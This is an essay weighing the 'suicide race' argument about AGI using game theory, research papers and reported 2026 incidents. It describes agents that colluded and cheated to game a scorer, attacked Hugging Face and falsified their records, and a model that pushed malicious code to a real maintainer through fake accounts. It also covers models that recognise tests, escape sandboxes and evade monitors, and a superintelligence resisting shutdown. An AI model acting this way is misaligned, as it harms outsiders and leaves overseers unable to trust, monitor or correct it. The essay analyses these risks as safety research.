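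People often reply that someone could switch a superintelligence off. Rendall and colleagues answer that it would have a strong reason to prevent this, since being switched off would frustrate almost any goal it had. It could spread copies of itself over the internet, steal secrets to bargain with, or persuade people to leave it running. They also cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its code and instructions for building it to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. A race would make that offer more tempting, because a losing government would have the most to gain from it.

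A few people reject the premise because they would welcome the outcome. The AI researcher Richard Sutton, for example, has asked why the smartest beings shouldn't become powerful. For someone with those values, a race that ends with AI in charge is not a suicide race. Tegmark predicts that this view would lose a global referendum, and he is very probably right.

Another objection is that permanent authoritarian rule is the likelier danger. One of Tegmark's readers answered it with a piece of probability theory:

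P(permanent authoritarian rule) = P(permanent authoritarian rule if people keep control of AI) × P(people keep control of AI)

Suppose two people agree that controlled AGI would lead to permanent authoritarian rule 80% of the time. One puts the chance of control at 90%, which implies a 72% risk of such rule. The other puts it at 20%, which implies a 16% risk. The gap comes entirely from their different estimates of control, though it can look like a disagreement about whether controlled AGI would lead to authoritarian rule.

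#### Building it in containment

Tegmark's definition doesn't specify whether the race ends when somebody builds AGI or when somebody releases it from the laboratory. One reader described people who expect to build AGI in a sealed laboratory, test it and release it only once they are confident they can control it. Such people might race even if they were sure they could never release it, because they would want to study it and learn what treaties and limits to insist on before a rival had its own. Warnings could backfire with them, because the more dangerous AGI sounds, the more they would spend on getting one to study. Only evidence that it would escape from the laboratory would deter them.

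This is a good objection because it gives a reason to race that holds even if nobody can safely use the result. But it depends on containment working, and OpenAI's agents have already broken out of a contained environment, though they are far from superintelligent. It also assumes that developers would keep the system sealed. A sealed AGI gives its owner knowledge but no lead over anyone, and companies now use their best models, before release, to help develop the next ones. The reader who raised the objection shared this worry and feared that developers would tighten their precautions only after an incident. If the system can plan and improve itself, they might not get the chance after a first escape.

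A Chinese official who learned of an American AGI in a sealed laboratory would have no way to know that the Americans only meant to study it.

### What a push by one side does

Tegmark writes that an entente strategy "virtually guarantees" that China will adopt one too, and that this virtually guarantees that both will cut corners. He offers little evidence for either step. One reader asked whether there was any reason to think China would hold back if the West did.

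The first step now looks overstated, since two years of fast American scaling have not visibly led China to race all-out. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, though they warn that the United States could provoke it. The second step has better support. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams and more enmity between them usually mean less safety, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have described being under pressure not to slow down.

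If control were certain to fail, the argument wouldn't need this premise, because a single developer working alone would be enough for a disaster. But if a careful developer with plenty of time might succeed, a country that starts a race may destroy its own chance of control.

### Three claims in one word

The word "hopium" runs together three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What would test it | What follows if only this claim is false |
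|---|---|---|
| Control will not be ready when AGI arrives | Research on alignment and tests of AI systems | The racers are right, and somebody can win |
| Racers expect that it will be ready | What they say and plan, in public and in private | They are gambling with their eyes open |
| That expectation is why they race | What they do when they lose confidence in control | They are mistaken, but correcting them would not stop them |

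The claim that nobody gains by racing depends on the first row and the premise that uncontrolled AGI is a disaster. The racers' beliefs don't affect whether the claim is true. If a bridge is out, drivers who race towards it all lose, whether they are ignorant, reckless or forced to keep up with the traffic.

The racers' beliefs matter to a different claim, that telling them the truth would end the race. This claim holds only if all three rows are true and the racers accept the evidence. Tegmark makes it when he explains to a reader why governments haven't already stopped. He writes that American and Chinese leaders "still haven't fully understood the game theory payout matrix" because a well-funded campaign has persuaded them that companies will probably work out how to control AGI in time. He compares this campaign to those that defended tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol.

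The tobacco comparison fits governments better than companies. Cigarette sellers could get rich while knowing that their product killed customers, but AI executives would suffer from a loss of control along with everyone else. The comparison therefore doesn't explain why company leaders would continue if they privately expected to lose control. If they sincerely expect to keep it, they aren't running a disinformation campaign. They could also fall in between, by sincerely believing a convenient story and paying to spread it. In 2023 Tegmark wrote more charitably that he truly believed the leaders of AGI companies had "the best intentions".

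Anthony Aguirre, another physicist at the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar claim in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He says each racer counts on holding the power of AGI without losing control of it, and he calls this dangerously wrong.

In a 2023 article in Time, Katja Grace suggests a weaker belief that would be enough to make someone race. She imagines a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by stepping carefully. One person thinks that sprinting might break the ice and drown them all, but expects to sprint more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway. Tan calls this reasoning the Saviour's Trap. It doesn't require a belief that the ice will hold, so proving that the ice is thin wouldn't be enough to stop the sprint, unless it was so thin that the extra care made no difference.

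An unfounded belief can also be true. A company could have no good reason to expect control and get it anyway, by luck or because alignment turns out to be easy. Its confidence would still have been hopium, but the race would not have been suicidal. Tegmark needs the stronger claim, that control will probably fail, to conclude that racing is a loss. The weaker claim, that the racers have no good grounds for their confidence, is easier to establish, and many people would consider it reason enough to stop someone from risking everyone's lives.

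### Agreement or abstention

Tegmark quotes the film *WarGames*, in which a computer concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". A reader replied that the only winning move is agreement, and that there is "quite some difference" between the two.

Tegmark's position has shifted. In 2023 he wrote of AI companies that "No player can pause alone." In 2024 he argued that the United States and China would each give up AGI alone out of self-interest, because neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party gains by letting a domestic company build something that would take away its power. Once both had prevented this at home, they would share an interest in preventing it everywhere else. The two statements are compatible, because a government, unlike a company, can stop all of its country's companies at once. But the objection applies to governments, because each also has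 a rival.

With the payoffs used earlier and a 20% chance of control, a party whose rival races regardless expects a payoff of 11 from racing and 2 from holding back. Tegmark's premise is that AGI will *probably* arrive before control, which is not enough to make holding back the best response to a rival that won't stop. One reader similarly argued that if the United States is confident that China will pursue AGI anyway, racing could be its best strategy even if an AI takeover is highly likely.

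Another reader thought Tegmark's argument could still work in two cases. In the first, both sides trust each other to apply the same standards everywhere, including in secret military projects, but that takes international cooperation. In the second, everyone knows that AGI would almost certainly be uncontrollable, so each side stops on its own, but people disagree about whether AGI could be controlled.

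So unless a country is nearly certain that control will fail, it needs some confidence that its rival will hold back before doing so itself, but it doesn't need much. If the chance of control is 20%, a country with these values should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 18% likely to do the same.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study when each of two unequal states should pause out of self-interest. Aguirre is one of the co-authors. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses to make its system as safe as possible, which costs it speed. The worse a catastrophe would be compared with the value of winning, the more attractive a pause becomes. The model produces four situations:

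- In "Safe Harmony", the catastrophe would be so bad that both states pause without needing any promise from the other. This is the world Tegmark describes.
- In "Trust", each state pauses if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt. Here the reader who wanted an agreement is right.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is far enough ahead to win anyway, but the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.
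- In "Preemption", both states race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.

Subversion is a problem for the idea that each country will stop out of self-interest, because the two countries can agree about the danger and still have different interests. Roussel and colleagues also find that states are more inclined to race when they are sure superintelligence is possible. Evidence that AGI is close, which Tegmark needs for his first premise, could therefore make it harder to persuade governments to stop.

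They acknowledge that there seems to be little room for a pause now, but they expect it to grow as people become more afraid of losing control. The states in their model respond to how bad they think a catastrophe would be, and they may be wrong. The model's assumptions are also more optimistic than Tegmark's in one respect. A state that pauses can still win, and if it does there is no catastrophe, so enough care always solves the control problem.

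### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against racing without taking a position on how likely control is to fail. They start from two assumptions that supporters of racing usually make. The first is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments are rational, care most about survival and understand what superintelligence would mean. Katzke and Futerman then try to show that anyone who accepts these assumptions should expect a race to go badly.

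The first danger is war. A government that saw its rival approaching a decisive advantage would regard it as a threat to its survival, and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this, and none of them helps the case for racing:

- The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and there is no need to beat it.
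- The project might stay secret, but it would need huge amounts of electricity, chips and staff.
- The rival might hold its fire because it expects to win, but then the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

The possibility of theft makes matters worse. If spies can steal the project's results, the rival keeps up without spending much, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack.

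The second danger is losing control. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also threaten its makers' survival if it escaped their control. If AI can provide a decisive advantage, then, losing control of it would be more severe. It would also be more likely, because a decisive advantage requires a very sudden leap in capability. If AI improved gradually, other countries could keep up or intervene. A sudden leap leaves little time to adapt methods of control that worked on weaker systems.

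The third danger remains even if the winner keeps control of the system, because the few people in charge of it could also overpower their own country's courts, legislature and voters. This might happen even in a country that raced to defend democracy.

A state has to get past all three dangers. If it had a 70% chance of surviving each, and the chances were independent, its chance of getting what it wanted would be only 34%. (These percentages are illustrative and do not come from Katzke and Futerman.)

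Because of these dangers, they consider the race a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks the chance of its rival cooperating is above one-ninth, or about 11%. They therefore think checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still work.

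But they also describe a case in which a rational state races. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. Building is then the lower risk, so the United States builds, even though it has made no mistake about the danger. By the same reasoning, if it were certain that China would go ahead, it would build even at a 90% risk of losing control. Changing its decision requires lowering the 20%, and that takes an agreement that the United States can verify.

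*The Manhattan Trap* makes a stronger case against Aschenbrenner than Tegmark does, because it uses Aschenbrenner's own assumptions. Its argument is weaker against people who don't share them. A company can race for revenue, or a country for faster economic growth, without believing in a decisive military advantage. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a government would risk nuclear war over a rival's seemingly harmless research, especially if its leaders thought superintelligence was science fiction. Leaders who thought that would also have less reason to race.

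Katzke and Futerman expected inspectors to be able to distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary commercial AI. That is hard to reconcile with the industry in 2026, when the companies closest to AGI train their most advanced systems to sell to the public.

### Control Inversion

Aguirre's argument concerns what the winner would actually have. *Control Inversion* (Aguirre, 2025) begins by defining meaningful human control as five abilities. People must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Aguirre argues that people could not keep these abilities over a superintelligence, for three reasons:

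- Control sets people against a system that is faster and better at strategy than they are, so they would eventually lose whatever limits they began with.
- Even if the system had exactly the right goals, it would think too fast and too deeply for people to direct it in any meaningful way.
- Competition and the money to be saved by delegating to AI would lead companies to weaken the controls they had.

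He illustrates the second reason with a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the speed of the rest of the company. While the chief executive sleeps for what feels like eight hours, 400 hours pass at the office, or more than two weeks. If the chief executive spends what feels like a week on a decision, the company waits almost a year. Even loyal staff would find this intolerable. As Clark (2025) explains in *Import AI 435*, they develop well-meaning ways to work around the chief executive, until the company runs itself and the chief executive approves what has already happened.

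Aguirre concludes that AI gives its users power while it is a tool, but takes power from them as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. He argues that the first country to build a superintelligence would not possess it for long, if at all, and that winning the race would only determine who introduced "an uncontrollable power into the world".

Aguirre's argument removes the motive for racing without assuming that anyone dies, whereas Tegmark's needs a disaster to make winning worthless. If Aguirre is right, a government that races for power loses even if the superintelligence treats people well, because the superintelligence would hold the power instead. This applies to the Chinese Communist Party as much as to the Pentagon.

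However, not everybody races for power. Someone who wants cures for diseases might be content with a superintelligence that nobody can overrule, as long as it has good goals. For that person, a failure of control in Aguirre's sense is not necessarily a disaster, and the important question is whether alignment works. Aguirre thinks people often confuse control with alignment, and he defines control strictly enough to separate the two. His case against control therefore does not by itself establish Tegmark's third premise.

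The story of the slow chief executive also has a weakness, because slow and poorly informed people do control faster organisations to some extent. Shareholders who meet once a year can still replace a board, and voters can dismiss a government whose daily work they never see. They do this by setting rules in advance and relying on auditors, courts and journalists who work as fast as the organisation does. To control a superintelligence this way, people would need other AI systems to monitor it and would have to trust those systems.

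Aguirre allows that there might be a technical path to control, through formally verified systems (those mathematically proved to meet a specification) and capabilities that expand only gradually. But to follow it, companies would have to almost completely reverse how they now work. His argument, like Tegmark's, is therefore mainly about the present course, and a company that changed course far enough could avoid both objections.

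Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the essay in his newsletter in November 2025. He found the story of the chief executive "quite persuasive" and said that reading such papers reminded him of the opening of a disaster film, when a scientist warns of an asteroid and nobody listens. He wrote that such arguments were getting harder to rebut because problems that Aguirre and others had predicted for years were now appearing in AI systems that people use. Anthropic released several more capable models over the following year.

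## How well founded is confidence in control?

In 2024, Tegmark's premise that AGI will probably arrive before anyone can control it rested mainly on his own judgement of the field. Two years later, there is much more evidence. AI agents have escaped from test environments and attacked outsiders, and evaluators have studied their actions and what they wrote at the time.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns systems that people could still switch off, so it mostly shows how well developers control current AI. Today's failures and successes bear on control of a superintelligence only if their causes would persist in a far more capable system.

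### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Most of the messages were about ways to cheat. About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

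The agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought the group's research would be useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part. METR also found that about 7% of the agents whose transcripts it examined had falsified parts of their own activity records.

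The agents did not need to do any of this. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags, but they didn't submit them because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have just submitted the flags.

Hundreds of agents attacked a company to get a passing score, though no one had given them a hostile goal. They showed no sign of seeking power, which is mildly reassuring about today's systems. It is less reassuring about later systems, because a more capable group with the same ordinary goal could do much more damage.

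Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation. They had about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They could not run the main model involved, and the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. METR could therefore establish in some detail what the agents under investigation did, but not why their training led them to do it.

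### An attack on a stranger

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident in the same month. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, which had open internet access while some safety filters were switched off. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs by Claude Mythos 5.

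In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. The project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) dates the behaviour to 25–28 July, so some of it may have gone unnoticed for up to three days.

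Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona", a character in the exercise. If it sincerely believed that, the attack resulted from a factual mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They simulated the moment before the attack and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the test. They then either let the model carry on or asked it about the maintainer.

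After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it carry on, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack brought this down to three samples out of 25. (Developers would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where it might carry more weight.)

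So the model could give the right answer without acting on it. Five of the six other models in this experiment, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, showed the same gap, though its size depended on how the researchers worded the question. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about training needed to confirm this.

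The researchers also compiled 15 kinds of clearly bad argument that the models gave about whether the maintainer was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". This matters for control because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning may accept the excuse. Anthropic concluded from its analysis of a similar incident that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did.

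Few people would trust an employee who knew the rules but broke them under pressure to finish a job and found reasons why they didn't apply. Yet companies are giving AI systems longer tasks and less supervision, and a superintelligence would presumably do most of its work under those conditions.

### Are newer models safer?

The best evidence for confidence in control is that newer Claude models behave much better than older ones. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

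| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
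| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 hardly ever attempted the attack, and they usually gave the right reason for refusing. GPT-5.5 never attempted it, but that result is less impressive, since a model that stops because of practical obstacles might go ahead once it can overcome them.

Anthropic's own tests show a similar fall. Help Net Security reported in November that Mythos 5.2, working in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a model can reach), used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios. The figure for Mythos 5 was 39%.

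But the newer models are also better at recognising tests. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's simulated runs, while the newer Claude models' reasoning mentioned this much more often. In a later AISI test, the rate was 96% for a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of the runs it believes are real work and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 2% of runs, an evaluator will measure a misbehavior rate of about 39%. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, the measured rate will be 1.6%, although the model is just as dangerous. The example is extreme, but test awareness alone could produce a drop as large as the one Anthropic measured.

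Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently separate the effect of better training from that of models' greater awareness of being tested. Both could have contributed, and researchers can find out by measuring how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test.

Anthropic has done part of this. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity and judged that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Opus 5. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) fairly criticises the main evidence for progress because the company offers almost no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

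Suspicion can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would in the real world. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it received were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, so its 32% attack rate could overstate what it would do in the real world. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model thinks the situation is fake, because Mythos 5 was just as ready to call a real person simulated.

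Searching for past incidents relies less on staged tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Each happened during a cybersecurity evaluation in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This suggests such behaviour has been rare, though few of those transcripts can have offered an opportunity for it. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four cases, which happened in January and was discovered only in August.

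Safeguards against misuse have improved as well. The time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to the British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. These results concern misuse by people, which is easier to prevent than it is to control a model whose own goals conflict with the rules.

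### What monitors can still see

A developer that cannot be sure of a model's goals can still watch what it does. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and companies often have a second model read the actions, the reasoning or both. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how this kind of oversight could erode. By December, AISI's tests showed that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

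One of these properties is that a model needs to write down its working to solve a hard problem. ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) (roughly, "AI has learned mental arithmetic, and can it dodge monitoring too?") reports AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model AISI had tested before could do this with problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes. As models become able to solve harder problems without written working, a monitor can learn less from reading their reasoning.

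AISI also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of runs overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, which suggests that a stronger sandbox still makes a monitor more useful.

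These tests measured ability, and the models were instructed to escape, so the results do not show that Mythos 5.2 would try to escape on its own. But a developer who relies on monitoring because alignment is uncertain needs the monitor to work even if the model does try.

This trend bears more directly on superintelligence than the incidents do. A company can correct a bad behavior in the next model, as Anthropic may have done with Mythos 5. But the loss of visibility seems to come from growing capability, so it should get worse as models improve unless developers find another way to see what a model is doing. Tools that read a model's internal activity are the most promising substitute, but they are not yet ready to replace written reasoning.

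### Why the evaluators call the risk low

Despite all this, the people who have looked most closely mostly agree that today's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

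Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

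This review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither before METR published it, and had already listed some of the same weaknesses. In the report, Anthropic warns that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow.

The reason for the low rating matters more than the rating. A risk that is low because alignment works may stay low as models improve, but one that is low because the models are weak will rise, and a superintelligence is by definition not weak. METR's agreement therefore supports using the models Anthropic had in July but gives almost no support to the belief that people could control an AGI.

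The margin may also be shrinking. In November, METR agreed in a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Similarly, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively accepts that the November models' misalignment risk is low, but objects to Anthropic's decision that they had not crossed the research threshold.

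### Asking AI to solve the problem

AI may be able to help solve alignment if people cannot do it in time. OpenAI's chief scientist is counting on automated researchers to do this, and the first results are encouraging. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

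The word "well-characterized" in the title matters because each of the ten failures came with a measure, so an agent could try an idea, look at the score and try again. Nobody has such a measure for whether a superintelligence would stay under control, so researchers have to judge which ideas are promising before they can test them, and models are worse at making such judgments.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two safety proposals, for 92 pairs that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These results suggest that more capable models don't necessarily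 judge safety research better.

Speed is another difficulty, because AI that accelerates safety research also accelerates the capability research that makes control harder. Suppose that, without AI's help, control would take eight more years of research and AGI would take four. If AI doubles the speed of both, control takes four years and AGI takes two, so AGI still comes first. To reverse the order, AI would have to speed up safety research more than twice as much as capability research. The results so far suggest the opposite, since METR measured its large speed-up on well-defined tasks and much of safety research is not well defined. A company could change the balance by assigning more of its automated researchers to safety, but it would then be choosing to race more slowly.

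Trusting automated alignment researchers is also a problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had impossible tasks and looked for a way to make it appear that they had completed them. Alignment researchers may sometimes face impossible tasks too. If an automated researcher could not find a way to control its successor, its developers would need it to admit that, and they might not be able to tell whether a solution it proposed was sound.

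The plan could still work. People can check some research more easily than they can produce it, and several different models could check one another. AI that fixes measurable faults quickly would also give human researchers more time for faults that are harder to measure. It is reasonable to hope that the plan will succeed, and some early evidence supports it, but nobody has yet shown that it works for the most important part of the problem.

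### What can anyone say about a superintelligence?

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), from Tegmark's research group, estimates how often weaker AI systems could control much stronger ones. Language models played four games in which a weaker model tries to stop a stronger one from deceiving it or escaping. Against a model with a 400-point advantage in general ability (a gap at which the stronger chess player would be expected to score about 10 points in 11 games), the best chain of increasingly capable overseers had an estimated success rate of only 9% to 52%, depending on the game. Tegmark puts the "Compton constant", the chance that a race to AGI ends in loss of control, at 90% or more. The main assumption is that results from simple games between language models carry over to real attempts to control a superintelligence.

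Going from results in these games to control of real AI systems is a large step. In the escape game, another language model decided whether the AI had got out, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that playing at escape is very different from escaping. The range of results across the games is more informative than any single figure. Oversight worked about five times as often in a debate, where a judge hears both sides, as in the escape game, so the chance of control probably depends a good deal on how developers set up the oversight.

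Evidence from 2026 supports the weaker version of the hopium argument, that people who are confident of controlling AGI lack good grounds for their confidence. AISI states that "Alignment is not solved", and METR found no strong case in Anthropic's report that the company's current models are aligned, let alone its future ones. The stronger version, that control will probably fail, remains a matter of judgement. The failures so far come from a few years of hurried development, and at least one company may have sharply reduced some of them within months.

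Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan do not assume that AI progress must lead to superintelligence, even if AI automates AI research, a prospect they take seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect AI's effects to be limited more by how quickly people and organisations change than by what AI can do. They also point to a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

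If they are right, the problem of controlling a superintelligence may be distant or never arise, and institutions will have time to adapt to the systems that do appear. This is an argument against Tegmark's first premise, that AGI may come soon, more than against his second, because it gives no reason to think that anyone could control a superintelligence if one were built. The chasm they describe would also slow automated safety research, which is largely open-ended.

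Surveys show that experts disagree widely. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some of them how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 10% and the average about 19%. They asked others how likely AI was to cause such an outcome in any way, and the median was 5%. The broader outcome cannot be less likely than the narrower one, so the wording of the question affected the answers.

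Severin Field's smaller survey of 111 experts, published in 2025, found that they tended to see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Evidently, many AI experts lack expertise in controlling it. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which might have changed some answers in either direction.

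In the earlier payoff table, a 10% chance of losing control produces a prisoner's dilemma, and Tegmark's 90% produces a stag hunt. The survey's median doesn't quite measure that chance, because it covers only the very worst outcomes and doesn't assume that anyone builds AGI in a race, which would presumably raise the danger. Even so, a company chief who believes the median researcher and one who believes Tegmark could accept every finding about the same incidents and still think they were playing different games.

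## Does racing depend on believing in control?

Tegmark thinks that telling the racers the truth about control would end the race. Whether he is right depends on what they believe now and whether changing their beliefs would change what they do. The people who decide how fast AI advances have said much about the danger, especially since the summer of 2026. Their public statements are imperfect evidence of what they think, because they are also addressing investors, staff, voters and rival governments. But they disagree so widely that no single false belief can explain why they all keep racing.

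### What the people in charge say

Dario Amodei thinks people can control AI if they are careful. In September 2025 he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" once AI surpasses human intelligence at 25%, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026). In November 2026 he wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. The two statements are compatible because Amodei rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. On that view, the 25% is partly a guess about how well people will choose.

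Sam Altman similarly said in September that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). He also accepts that AI might escape human control (Umoh, *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, 2026). Demis Hassabis said at Davos in January that a slightly slower pace might be good, and that he would support a pause if every company and country joined in (Transformer, *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*).

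Elon Musk fits the hopium argument badly, because he doesn't expect people to stay in control. In July he told The Economist that people probably wouldn't be in charge in ten years, and compared them to chimpanzees living alongside a far more intelligent species. When the interviewer reminded him of his earlier estimate that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of wiping out humanity, he replied that the risk is "not zero" but that the most likely outcome is abundance for everyone (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). He added that if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it". Evidence that nobody can control a superintelligence would therefore do little to change his mind. Someone would have to persuade him that an uncontrolled superintelligence would treat people badly.

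President Trump publicly dismisses the danger. On 13 September he said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", according to The New Indian Express' *Trump dismisses AI safety warnings as 'negative' forces* (2026). The New Daily's *Trump* (2026) reports that the next day he called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Yet within two weeks his government had agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents, which it would have little reason to want if it expected none. His public remarks may reflect what he wants voters and markets to hear more than what he thinks.

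Mark Zuckerberg's position is less clear. In July he argued that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions" and expressed surprise at how much people were talking about doom, according to Semafor. Meta AI's chief scientist signed the employees' call for pacing the same week, so both views exist within Meta.

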